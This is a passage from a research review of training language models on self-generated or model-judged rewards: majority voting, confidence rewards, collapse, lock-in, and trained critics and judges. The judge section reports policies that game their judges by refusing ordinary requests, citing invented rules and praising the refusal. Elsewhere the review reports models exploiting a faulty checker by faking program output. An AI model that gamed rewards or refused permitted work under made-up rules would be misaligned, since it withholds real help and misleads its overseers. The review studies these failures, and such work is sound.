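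He and colleagues turned these differences into a test. They trained seven models on votes under harsh settings, and the models collapsed between update 14 and update 195. Those that lasted longer also gained more from later training on correct answers. Time to collapse predicted these gains better than a test-time measure did, the gap between how often a model gets at least one of 256 attempts right and how often it gets a single attempt right. A developer needs the true answers to detect collapse, although He and colleagues say the test needs no answer key, because they define collapse as the point where the vote's rewards match the true rewards less than 1% of the time.

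### Confidence and code

Voting is harder to apply to programs, because two correct programs can look completely different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a related method that rewarded a model for being confident in its own output. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four measures of confidence and compared the results with training on real test cases.

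Early results again looked good, with the best confidence reward reaching 16.6% on a set of programming problems after 30 updates, compared with 15.4% after 100 updates with test cases. Then the models' answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer, and accuracy levelled off or fell, in the worst case to 9.3%. Confidence had risen for both right and wrong programs, so it no longer separated them well.

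Jin and colleagues also tried using confidence as a warm-up before training on test cases. With one of the rewards, switching after 50 updates gave 15.1%, about the same as using test cases from the start. Switching after 105 updates gave only 12.0%, and 40 further updates on test cases didn't make up the loss. With two of the other rewards, switching late lowered the result by less than half a point.

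Majority voting can still work for programs if the developer runs them and compares their outputs. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) generates test inputs without known outputs, runs every sampled program on them, and finds the most common output for each input. A program's reward is the share of inputs on which it produces that output. A program that fails on one unusual input therefore loses only a little reward, whereas a vote on whole programs would count it as wrong. Like other forms of majority voting, this method can't detect shared errors, so programs with the same bug will produce matching outputs and earn a high reward.

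## When wrong majority labels still give the right update

Training a model on its own majority votes corrects some wrong majorities, even though the vote on any single question only returns the answer the model already gives most often. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the majority of 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of the 66, or about 20%. Drawing new samples without training the model would correct only about 7%. The majority became wrong on three of the 68 problems where it had been right before training.

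He et al. found something similar when they trained a model on one problem at a time, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. On 22 of 25 problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. But when they trained on six problems for which the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, the model began solving two other problems it had previously got wrong. Training on some problems can therefore help the model solve others, even when the labels are wrong.

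### What a wrong label does to its own question

Training computes a gradient for each question in a batch, then applies the sum of these gradients to weights that all the questions share. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a question's output came from that question's own gradient. With 64 or 128 questions per batch, the share was between 0.09% and 0.38% for two Qwen3 models. For a Llama model with 64 questions per batch, it was 0.83%.

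On the smaller Qwen3 model, even a single small step along a question's own gradient changed that question's output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an equally small step along another question's gradient.

The rest of the batch can therefore easily outweigh a wrong label. Wilson and colleagues looked at 76 questions in the first training batch that had wrong majority labels. They calculated that a small step along the batch's combined gradient would still raise expected accuracy on 82% of them.

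The gold update is the update that an answer key would produce from the same sampled answers. The update from majority labels differs from it only because of questions where the majority is wrong. The errors from those questions largely cancel if they push the weights in unrelated directions, but add up as fast as the correct signal if they all push the same way.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into two parts:

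vote update = (1 − shrinkage) × gold update + misdirection.

Shrinkage is the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the majority-label update. With a shrinkage of 0.2, the model moves 80% as far in the gold direction. Like the low reward variance discussed earlier, shrinkage slows training without changing where the model ends up, and the Adam optimiser makes up for much of the slowdown. Misdirection is the component of the majority-label update at right angles to the gold update, and it moves the model in a direction that the gold update does not.

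How much misdirection remains in a large batch depends on error coherence, the average cosine between the errors of different questions, counting only the part of each error at right angles to the gold update. The cosine measures alignment and is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two in opposite directions.

Let R be the length of the misdirection divided by the length of the gold update. Then

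R² = εk² × [1 + (εB − 1)c] ÷ [1 + (B − 1)g],

where B is the number of questions in the batch, ε is the share with a wrong majority, c is the error coherence and g is the coherence of the gold gradients. The remaining term, k, is the typical size of one question's error relative to one question's gold gradient.

If c is zero, R shrinks towards zero once B is much larger than 1/g, however many labels are wrong. If c is above zero, R approaches εk√(c/g) instead, so even a very large batch does not bring it to zero. This is because a hundred unrelated vectors of equal length add up to a vector only about ten times as long as one of them, while a hundred aligned vectors add up to one a hundred times as long.

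The table shows the angle between the vote update and the gold update when 40% of the labels are wrong, k is 1, the gold gradients have a coherence of 0.02, and there is no shrinkage.

| Questions in the batch | Error coherence 0 | Error coherence 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29° | 30° |
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 4,096 | 4° | 22° |

The error rate is the same in both columns. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had a coherence of 0.022 on questions where the majority vote was correct and 0.007 on questions where it was wrong. The vote's errors had a coherence of 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as a random reward. The shared part of the gold signal exceeded the part specific to single questions once a batch had about 37 to 50 questions, and Wilson and colleagues used 256 in each training step.

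Random label flips are the simplest case of unrelated errors. If each reward has the same chance ε of being flipped, and ε is below one half, the average update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update. Flipping 20% of rewards shrinks the average update by 40% but doesn't change its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same factor with a different analysis, in which progress depends on the rate at which a checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For random flips, this difference is 1 − 2ε. When it is positive, errors mainly slow learning. When it is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

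### Comparing rewards by their gradients

To compare rewards, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every sampled answer. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same answers.

Even two gold updates don't agree perfectly if they come from different questions, since most of each question's gradient is specific to it. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and checked whether the vote update from one half matched the gold update from the other as well as two gold updates matched each other. They also estimated what the cosine between vote and gold would be without this sampling noise:

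corrected cosine = vote–gold cosine ÷ √(gold–gold cosine × vote–vote cosine).

| Starting model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

A true cosine can't exceed 1, but an estimate can by chance. The estimate's precision varies by model. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 95% interval starts at 0.988, which rules out angles above about 9 degrees. For the smaller Llama model, it starts at 0.921, so the true angle could be as large as 23 degrees.

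The next comparison keeps the error rate about the same but changes the pattern of errors. Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the gold rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers, first at random and then by length. The length rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right, so its errors on every question favoured shorter answers.

| Reward | Rewards that disagree with the answer key | Corrected cosine with gold |
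|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length, more of them | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| One sampled answer, chosen at random, as the label | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Length alone | not applicable | −0.415 |

The majority vote had fewer errors to cancel than the 20% flips did. But flipping 10% of rewards by length lowered the cosine to 0.77, so a low error rate alone can't explain the vote's cosine of 0.997.

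The reward model's cosine of 0.982 also looks excellent, since it corresponds to an angle of only about 11 degrees. But its errors had a coherence of 0.054, against 0.0003 for the vote, because it favoured the same kinds of answer on every question. A policy can learn to produce more of those answers. The reward models in earlier sections often helped at first and did harm later, and a cosine measured on the starting model does not show whether that will happen.

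Confidence rewards varied more between models. One such reward, corrected for answer length, had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models and 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Full training runs with a deliberately faulty checker support the distinction between how often a checker errs and which errors it makes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals. Random checker errors mostly delayed learning. Errors that rejected correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format.

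Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. In one set of runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that one of the models reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A model could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program and then made up the output.

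Both words create an error that is the same on every question, so how bad the outcome will be depends on the behaviour that earns the false reward as well as on coherence. Egashira and colleagues also found that training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A gradient comparison on the starting model could miss such an error for the same reason that a small best-of-n test can miss a rare exploit.

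Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate, but their survey includes a result that the theory of random flips doesn't explain. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate.

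### Fresh labels and frozen ones

Two sets of labels can be almost equally accurate and still differ greatly as training signals. At step 20 of the vote run, Wilson and colleagues labelled the current model's answers twice, once with that model's own majority vote and once with the frozen starting model's.

| | Fresh labels | Frozen model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct label | 35% | 33% |
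| Share of the gold update delivered | 98% | 63% |
| Misdirection (R) | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The update from the frozen labels had a smaller component in the gold direction than the update from the fresh labels, and its angle to the gold update was about 25 degrees instead of 14. Wilson and colleagues link the fresh labels' advantage to the current model's votes, which had become more concentrated during training. They recommend labelling with the current model.

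That advice is compatible with Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, even though stored votes made training more stable there at similar accuracy. A shorter step slows training more than it reduces final accuracy, and stored labels stay the same even if the model starts to collapse. Fresh labels may be better for short runs and stored labels for long ones, though nobody has compared them by run length.

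### Where the trained models ended up

Nearly identical updates still produced models that differed in accuracy. Wilson and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on votes and another on the answer key, using the same questions at every step, and tested both on MATH-500 after step 20. Single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with the answer key. Majority-vote accuracy across 64 samples (maj@64) rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with the answer key.

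Training on votes thus achieved about 90% of the answer key's gain for single answers but only about a quarter of its gain for maj@64. Most of the benefit came from making single answers more like the majority answer, as the analysis of one question at a time predicts. Majority answers that went from wrong to right added a small further gain.

Increasing the batch from 256 to 512 questions per step didn't help much. At step 10, the vote-trained model still trailed on the hardest problems, scoring 54.5% against 58.2%, although the difference was within the margin of error. Averaging over more questions had already removed most of the error it could, so the remaining gap probably has another cause.

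Each of these runs also lasted only 26 steps, or 52 weight updates, whereas the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues saw came after several hundred. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, and it belongs to a family that can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

### The same question again and again

The training set had 29,000 problems, so a wrong vote on any one of them was unlikely to recur. TTRL, by contrast, trains on the same small set of questions many times, so the updates from each question accumulate.

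Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied the extreme case of training on a single question. They used multiple-choice questions with ten options and trained on votes until one option reached a probability of 95%, which they call lock-in. Two options are often close at the start, and because each update uses a small sample, either can win the first few votes by chance. Each win makes an option more likely to win the next vote, so chance decides the outcome long before lock-in.

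If each option's score can change independently, the chance that the second-placed option wins is approximately

P(Z > gap ÷ (σ√η)).

Z is a standard normal random variable, the gap is the difference in log probability between the two leading options, η is the effective step size, and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. Hwang and colleagues prove that this lock-in law becomes exact as the steps become very small.

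For example, if a question has three options that start at 40%, 35% and 25%, and each update uses eight votes, the gap is log(40/35), or 0.13, and σ is about 0.46. The second option wins about 18% of the time with η = 0.1 but about 0.2% of the time with η = 0.01, because with the smaller η the model averages over many more votes before either option pulls ahead.

In a real network, options share weights, so an update that lowers an unpopular option can also lower one of the leading options. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. The simple law ignores spillover and failed badly, and they had to multiply its step size by 12 to 40 to fit the results. They then measured, before training, how changing each option's score would affect the others, and used those measurements to simulate every run 2,000 times.

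They fixed the predictions and the tests before training and saved digital fingerprints of the files to show that nothing changed afterwards. For comparison, they fitted a statistical model to the actual outcomes, using only the starting probabilities. They compared the two using the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, for which lower is better. On 2,002 runs with settings they hadn't trained with before, the simulation scored 0.149 and the fitted model 0.224, even though the fitted model used the results. The simulation also scored better on a Llama model and a larger Qwen model. Its probabilities were somewhat overconfident for the two smaller models and too cautious for the larger one.

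On some questions, the model's most common answer was wrong at the start of training and its second most common was right. The right answer eventually took first place in 19% of runs with four votes per update, 15% with eight and 12% with 32. More votes give a more reliable estimate of the model's favourite answer at test time, but in training that reliability gives a correct second-place answer less chance to overtake a wrong favourite.

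Lock-in also seems permanent. Hwang and colleagues kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 options that had locked in lost its lead. A similar pattern appears in maths problems with open-ended answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, and found that the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training.

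### From one question to many

Hwang and colleagues also trained on sets of questions together, which connects their results to those of Wilson and colleagues. In sets of two, a question's own updates supplied 80% of the push on the gap between its leading options. That share fell to 24% in sets of 16 and 8% in sets of 64. In the largest sets, the option that started in the lead won 68% of the time, close to the 67% predicted by the simulation. When the same questions were trained separately, it won 83% of the time.

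A wrong majority label therefore affects the model's answer to its own question most when the training set is small and training repeats the same questions. When training uses many new questions, the update's effect across questions matters more, and that effect can be right even when the individual label is wrong. Both effects can occur in one run, as they did when He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which the majority answers were mostly wrong.

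Hwang and colleagues tested only single-letter answers without written reasoning, and they left out the clipping and KL penalty that many training runs use. It is unknown whether their predictions would hold for long solutions.

### When unrelated errors become shared

Fresh questions avoid lock-in, but they don't stop a model from collapsing to the same answer for every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation using a mathematical model. In this model, each question has two possible answers and its own adjustable parameter, and one further parameter shifts all the questions towards the same answer.

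At first, the most common answer differs between questions, so their updates to the shared parameter cancel. A chance imbalance then shifts every question slightly towards one answer. Questions that haven't settled produce a few more votes for that answer, which enlarges the shift. Meanwhile, each question is settling on its own answer, and once it has settled, the shared parameter has less effect on it.

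The number of questions determines which process wins. With N questions, each gets only 1/N of the training, so its own preference strengthens more slowly as N grows. The shared parameter receives pushes from all of them, and its growth rate doesn't depend on N. Collapse occurs above a critical number of questions, roughly

log(1/δ) ÷ (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, λ is how strongly the shared parameter moves each question, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain.

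For example, suppose the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, training uses three samples per question and λ is 0.1. With the constant from Ding's simulations, the critical number is about 500, and doubling λ lowers it to about 125. These values of λ are only illustrative, but such a threshold would explain why He and colleagues saw stable training with 128 problems and collapse with 512. In Ding's model, questions where the model initially gives its preferred answer more than about 79% of the time reduce the shared shift instead of enlarging it. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' success with easy problems.

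Wilson and colleagues may have measured the beginning of such a drift. They compared the vote's errors at nine successive steps and found an average cosine of 0.03 between steps, versus 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold gradients. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Nobody has tracked this small shared component over a longer run to see whether it grows enough to cause a collapse.

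Ding tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Predictions made from the starting network ranked runs by risk, but as yes-or-no forecasts they were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Rewarding the network for varied answers across the batch stopped it from favouring one answer everywhere, but a different shared pattern took over and accuracy still fell.

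## Critiques: for revising, for judging and for training

A critique can guide a revision, inform a judge's verdict or score, or help to produce training data.

In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who read these critiques found more flaws. CriticGPT, a code critic that OpenAI described in 2024, helped people find bugs but also reported some that didn't exist. A model may act on an invented bug and turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a person can check the report and ignore it.

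### Fixing wrong answers without breaking right ones

The obvious way to train a critic for revision is to reward it when the revised answer is right. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for programming problems, with a method they call CTRL. They trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the critic, while another copy, with fixed weights, wrote and revised the programs. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions and a verdict on whether the program was correct.

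The critic first learned from critiques that the model had written after seeing how each program did on its tests. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the critic whenever the revised program passed every test. At test time, the critic saw only the problem and the program. The results below are for CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, and all figures are percentages of all programs.

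| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Passed after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| Untrained Qwen | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| After supervised training | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4o | 4.85 | 2.06 | 10.67 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |

GPT-4o's critiques fixed slightly more programs than the fully trained critic's, but broke more than twice as many. The critic with only supervised training broke 38% of the programs that were already correct, which cancelled most of its benefit.

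Broken answers matter even more over several rounds. If each round fixes a share f of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones, accuracy settles at

f ÷ (f + b).

If a critic fixes 30% of the wrong programs and breaks 10% of the correct ones in each round, accuracy eventually levels off at 75%. If it breaks 30%, accuracy levels off at 50%. Real programs don't follow the formula exactly, since the easiest mistakes probably get fixed first. With the trained critic, the pass rate rose to 14.18% after two rounds, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five.

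The trained critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o, write programs. Five rounds with the critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 20.61% to 25.45%, while five rounds with its own critiques left the rate unchanged. On two easier programming benchmarks, the critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate by less than two points.

### Good advice and poor verdicts

Reinforcement learning made the CTRL critic much better at guiding revisions but hardly improved its judgements of whether programs were correct. Out of 100, its score for recognising failing programs rose from 41.3 to 45.0, while its score for passing ones fell from 95.5 to 93.2.

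Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found the same problem in a more severe form. They trained a three-billion-parameter critic on grade-school maths with three different rewards, all based on the revised answer:

- **Right answer.** The critic earned 1 if the revised answer was right.
- **Improvement.** The critic earned the change in correctness from the original answer to the revised one.
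- **Correction.** The critic earned 1 for a wrong answer that became right, but only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right.

The right-answer and improvement rewards made the critic too cautious, and it left many mistakes uncorrected. The correction reward made it too aggressive, which caused more right answers to be changed. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

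For example, suppose 66% of a model's answers are right. The model keeps an answer if the critic approves it and revises it if the critic objects. Revising fixes 20% of wrong answers but breaks 30% of right ones. The table gives the average reward for three ways a critic might behave.

| Critic's behaviour | Right-answer reward | Correction reward | Share of verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
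| Objects to everything | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Always gives the right verdict | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A critic that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones scores best by approving everything under the right-answer reward and by objecting to everything under the correction reward. Perfect verdicts would score higher in both cases, but the incentive to learn them is weak. Under the right-answer reward, a critic with perfect verdicts would score only 0.07 more than one that approves everything, because the model can't fix most of its wrong answers even when the critic identifies them. If the critic were rewarded for the verdict itself, the difference would be 0.34, about five times as large.

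The improvement reward can't solve this, because for any given answer it differs from the right-answer reward by an amount that doesn't depend on the critique. Critiques of that answer therefore rank the same under both rewards.

### Rewarding the verdict as well

Xi and colleagues therefore trained their critic in two stages. In the first, they rewarded only correct verdicts. In the second, they rewarded correct revised answers, added 0.2 for a correct verdict, and used a KL penalty to keep the critic close to where the first stage had left it. These are their results on MATH with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model:

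| Critic's training | Accuracy after revision | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Supervised only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL's revision reward | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The critic trained only in the first stage gave far better verdicts than the critic trained with CTRL's reward but was no better at guiding revisions, so verdict accuracy alone wouldn't have identified the more useful critic. Training in both stages gave the best results on both measures. It beat CTRL's reward by more than 13 points on verdicts, but by only 2.5 points on revised answers.

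Supervised training can produce the opposite weakness, a critic that judges answers accurately but gives little help in revising them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 critiques whose verdicts were right. The model's verdict accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision barely changed, from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many critiques had the right verdict but shallow or faulty reasoning, or located a mistake without explaining how to correct it.

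They then used reinforcement learning with a reward in two parts:

reward = 1 for a right verdict + share of revised answers that are right.

The second part counts only when the original answer was wrong and the critic identified it as wrong, so a critic can't earn it by objecting to correct answers.

To save compute, Tang and colleagues first rewarded verdicts alone for 600 steps, which raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%. Another 300 steps raised it to 19.6% with the verdict reward alone and 21.2% with both parts of the reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding verdicts, although supervised training on correct verdicts had barely helped. The critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning, so the critic may have learned to check the work instead of guessing.

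The revision reward helped less with a stronger reasoning model, adding 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowering accuracy on two other maths tests. That critic was more useful for removing bad answers before a majority vote. With 64 samples per problem, removing them raised the vote's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 62.0% to 68.1%.

### When a revision reward also improves judging

A critic can improve at judging without being rewarded for its verdicts. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RCO, used to train critics on dialogue, summaries, questions, maths and code. For each critique, a model wrote five revised answers, and a larger model compared each one with the original answer. The critique's reward was the share of these comparisons that the revised answer won, with ties counting as half.

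Accuracy on MATH after revision rose from 25.4% to 32.3% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama critic. The critic's score also rose from 69.7 to 77.6 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Xi and colleagues. Their critics had to say whether a single answer was right, so approving too often or too rarely made many of their verdicts wrong. On RewardBench, a critic chooses between two answers, and it can still choose correctly if it is equally harsh on both. Revision rewards may improve a critic's ability to compare answers without correcting how readily it approves them. Xie and colleagues tested the CTRL critic on single programs and also on JudgeBench, where it picked the better of two answers 64.3% of the time, about as often as stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a comparison with other models can't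 show how much of that skill came from the revision reward.

Yu and colleagues also trained a critic on a larger model's preferences between critiques, without considering the revisions those critiques led to. This lowered the Llama critic's RewardBench score to 65.6. When people compared critiques, they preferred RCO's 38.0% of the time and the alternative 29.5% of the time. For the revised answers, they preferred those made with RCO critiques 47.5% of the time and the alternative 27.0% of the time. A critique's appeal to a reader is therefore a poor measure of how much it will help a model.

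In all four of these studies, researchers trained the critic and kept the answering model's weights fixed. The critic's training signal was how useful its critiques were at test time. A critic that improves by this measure might still give bad rewards to a model trained to score well with it.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Several researchers have tried letting a judge write out its assessment before scoring an answer, which usually makes its verdicts more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these reasoning judges also give better training rewards. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the reward-model survey discussed earlier.)

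Liu and colleagues used a stronger model in place of people, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in their work on reward models. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

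1 − (predicted score − gold score)² ÷ 81,

where 81 is the square of the largest possible error. This second stage mainly stopped them from producing badly formatted output.

The researchers then trained three policies with four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using the judges as rewards. Throughout training, they scored the policies with both the training judge and the gold judge.

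Every non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking. The policies' scores from the training judge rose to almost 9, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The next table compares these results with how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

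| Judge used as reward | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell through reward hacking |
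| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell through reward hacking |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers didn't predict its training results. The 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned the gold judge's reasoning agreed with the gold judge less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, but policies trained with the smaller judge reached much higher gold scores. Reasoning alone wasn't enough. Judges that developed their reasoning through reinforcement learning failed, and so did a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, although its policies declined less than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

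The amount of reasoning also mattered. An eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to more severe hacking than one that wrote about 200, and neither worked as well as the judge that wrote nearly 1,000.

### What the high scores were for

The rising gold scores did not mean the answers were good. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 late outputs from the Llama policy, they found the same trick throughout. The policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added text praising the refusal. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused to write any text, and the gold judge gave the response 9 out of 9.

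The researchers had already added warnings about manipulative answers to the judge's instructions. They tried several further changes to counter this trick, but it still fooled the gold judge.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. The policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ranked above Gemini 2.5. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored about as well as OpenAI's o3 on both creative writing and hard requests, again by manipulating the judge.

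Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge must learn the gold judge's reasoning to work well. Another possible explanation is that, by imitating that reasoning, the smaller judges may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool them also learned to fool the gold judge. The non-reasoning judges had different weaknesses, which the gold judge could recognise. If so, the gold score falls when the gold judge can still detect the hacking and may rise only because it can't.

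The experiment shows that a reasoning judge can train a policy to do well by a stronger judge's standards, but not that this makes the policy more useful to people. The Llama policy was plainly useless late in training.

A test on a fixed model could easily have missed the trick. The rapid rise began only after the policies had produced at least 700,000 answers, and each update had made high-scoring behaviour more common. The best-of-16 test on 500 questions in the earlier example samples only 8,000 answers, all from the starting model.

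### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge's written reasons can reveal faults that its verdicts don't. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, the larger model from *Reward Reasoning Model*. Their verdict accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. Yet an eight-billion-parameter policy improved when trained on rewards from Qwen3-14B and got worse when trained on rewards from RRM-32B, though the reward rose in both cases.

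RRM-32B had successfully trained a policy in the paper that introduced it, where the reward was an Elo rating. Lai and colleagues instead gave a reward of +1 if the policy's answer beat a stored reference answer and −1 if it didn't. They also used different training prompts, so the cause of the difference in results is unclear.

They suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for bad reasons. In their example, someone describes a presentation that went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but only because it uses bullet points. On a fixed set of answers, this judge is right whenever the better answer also has more bullet points. But a policy trained on its verdicts can score well by adding bullet points to every answer.

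To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each verdict and check whether the judge's reasons matched it. For HelpSteer3, a dataset with human comments on pairs of answers, Gemini combined the comments into one explanation. Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if its reasons also match:

fidelity = verdict accuracy × share of right verdicts with matching reasons.

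On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. RRM-32B therefore had a lower fidelity score (30.6 compared with 44.5), even though its verdicts were slightly more accurate.

The researchers also trained new judges from two Qwen3 models. They rewarded some judges for every correct verdict and others, using the R-Align method, only when the reasons matched too. They then used each judge to train a policy that had initially averaged 53.9 on eight tests.

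| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Fidelity | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, unchanged | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Rewarding only verdicts made the larger judge more accurate but lowered its fidelity. R-Align raised both and produced the best policy at each size.

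Lai and colleagues report that the judges' verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the trained policies' averages, while fidelity correlated at 0.95. These correlations were computed from only seven judges. The paper doesn't give the number of judges, but the six in its table plus RRM-32B reproduce the correlations if RRM-32B's policy averaged about 55.

Without RRM-32B, the correlations are about 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so most of the difference depends on one judge. That judge still matters, because a developer who looked only at verdict accuracy would have had no reason to avoid it. But seven judges, all but one of them based on two Qwen3 models, aren't enough to establish how well fidelity would predict training results in general.

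Another problem is that the correlation uses the policies' average scores, which mostly reflect success with other model judges. After training with the larger R-Align judge, the policy gained between 13 and 34 points on three conversational tests, all of which use a model to judge the answers. It lost between 0.4 and 1.4 points on the five tests of maths, science, code and precise instructions. Liu and colleagues showed that a policy can manipulate one of the conversational tests, Arena-Hard, though there is no sign of this here.

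R-Align did preserve skills better than training the judge on verdicts alone. Averaged over the same five tests, its policies scored 1.7 points higher with the smaller judge and 1.2 points higher with the larger one.

### Learning from human critiques

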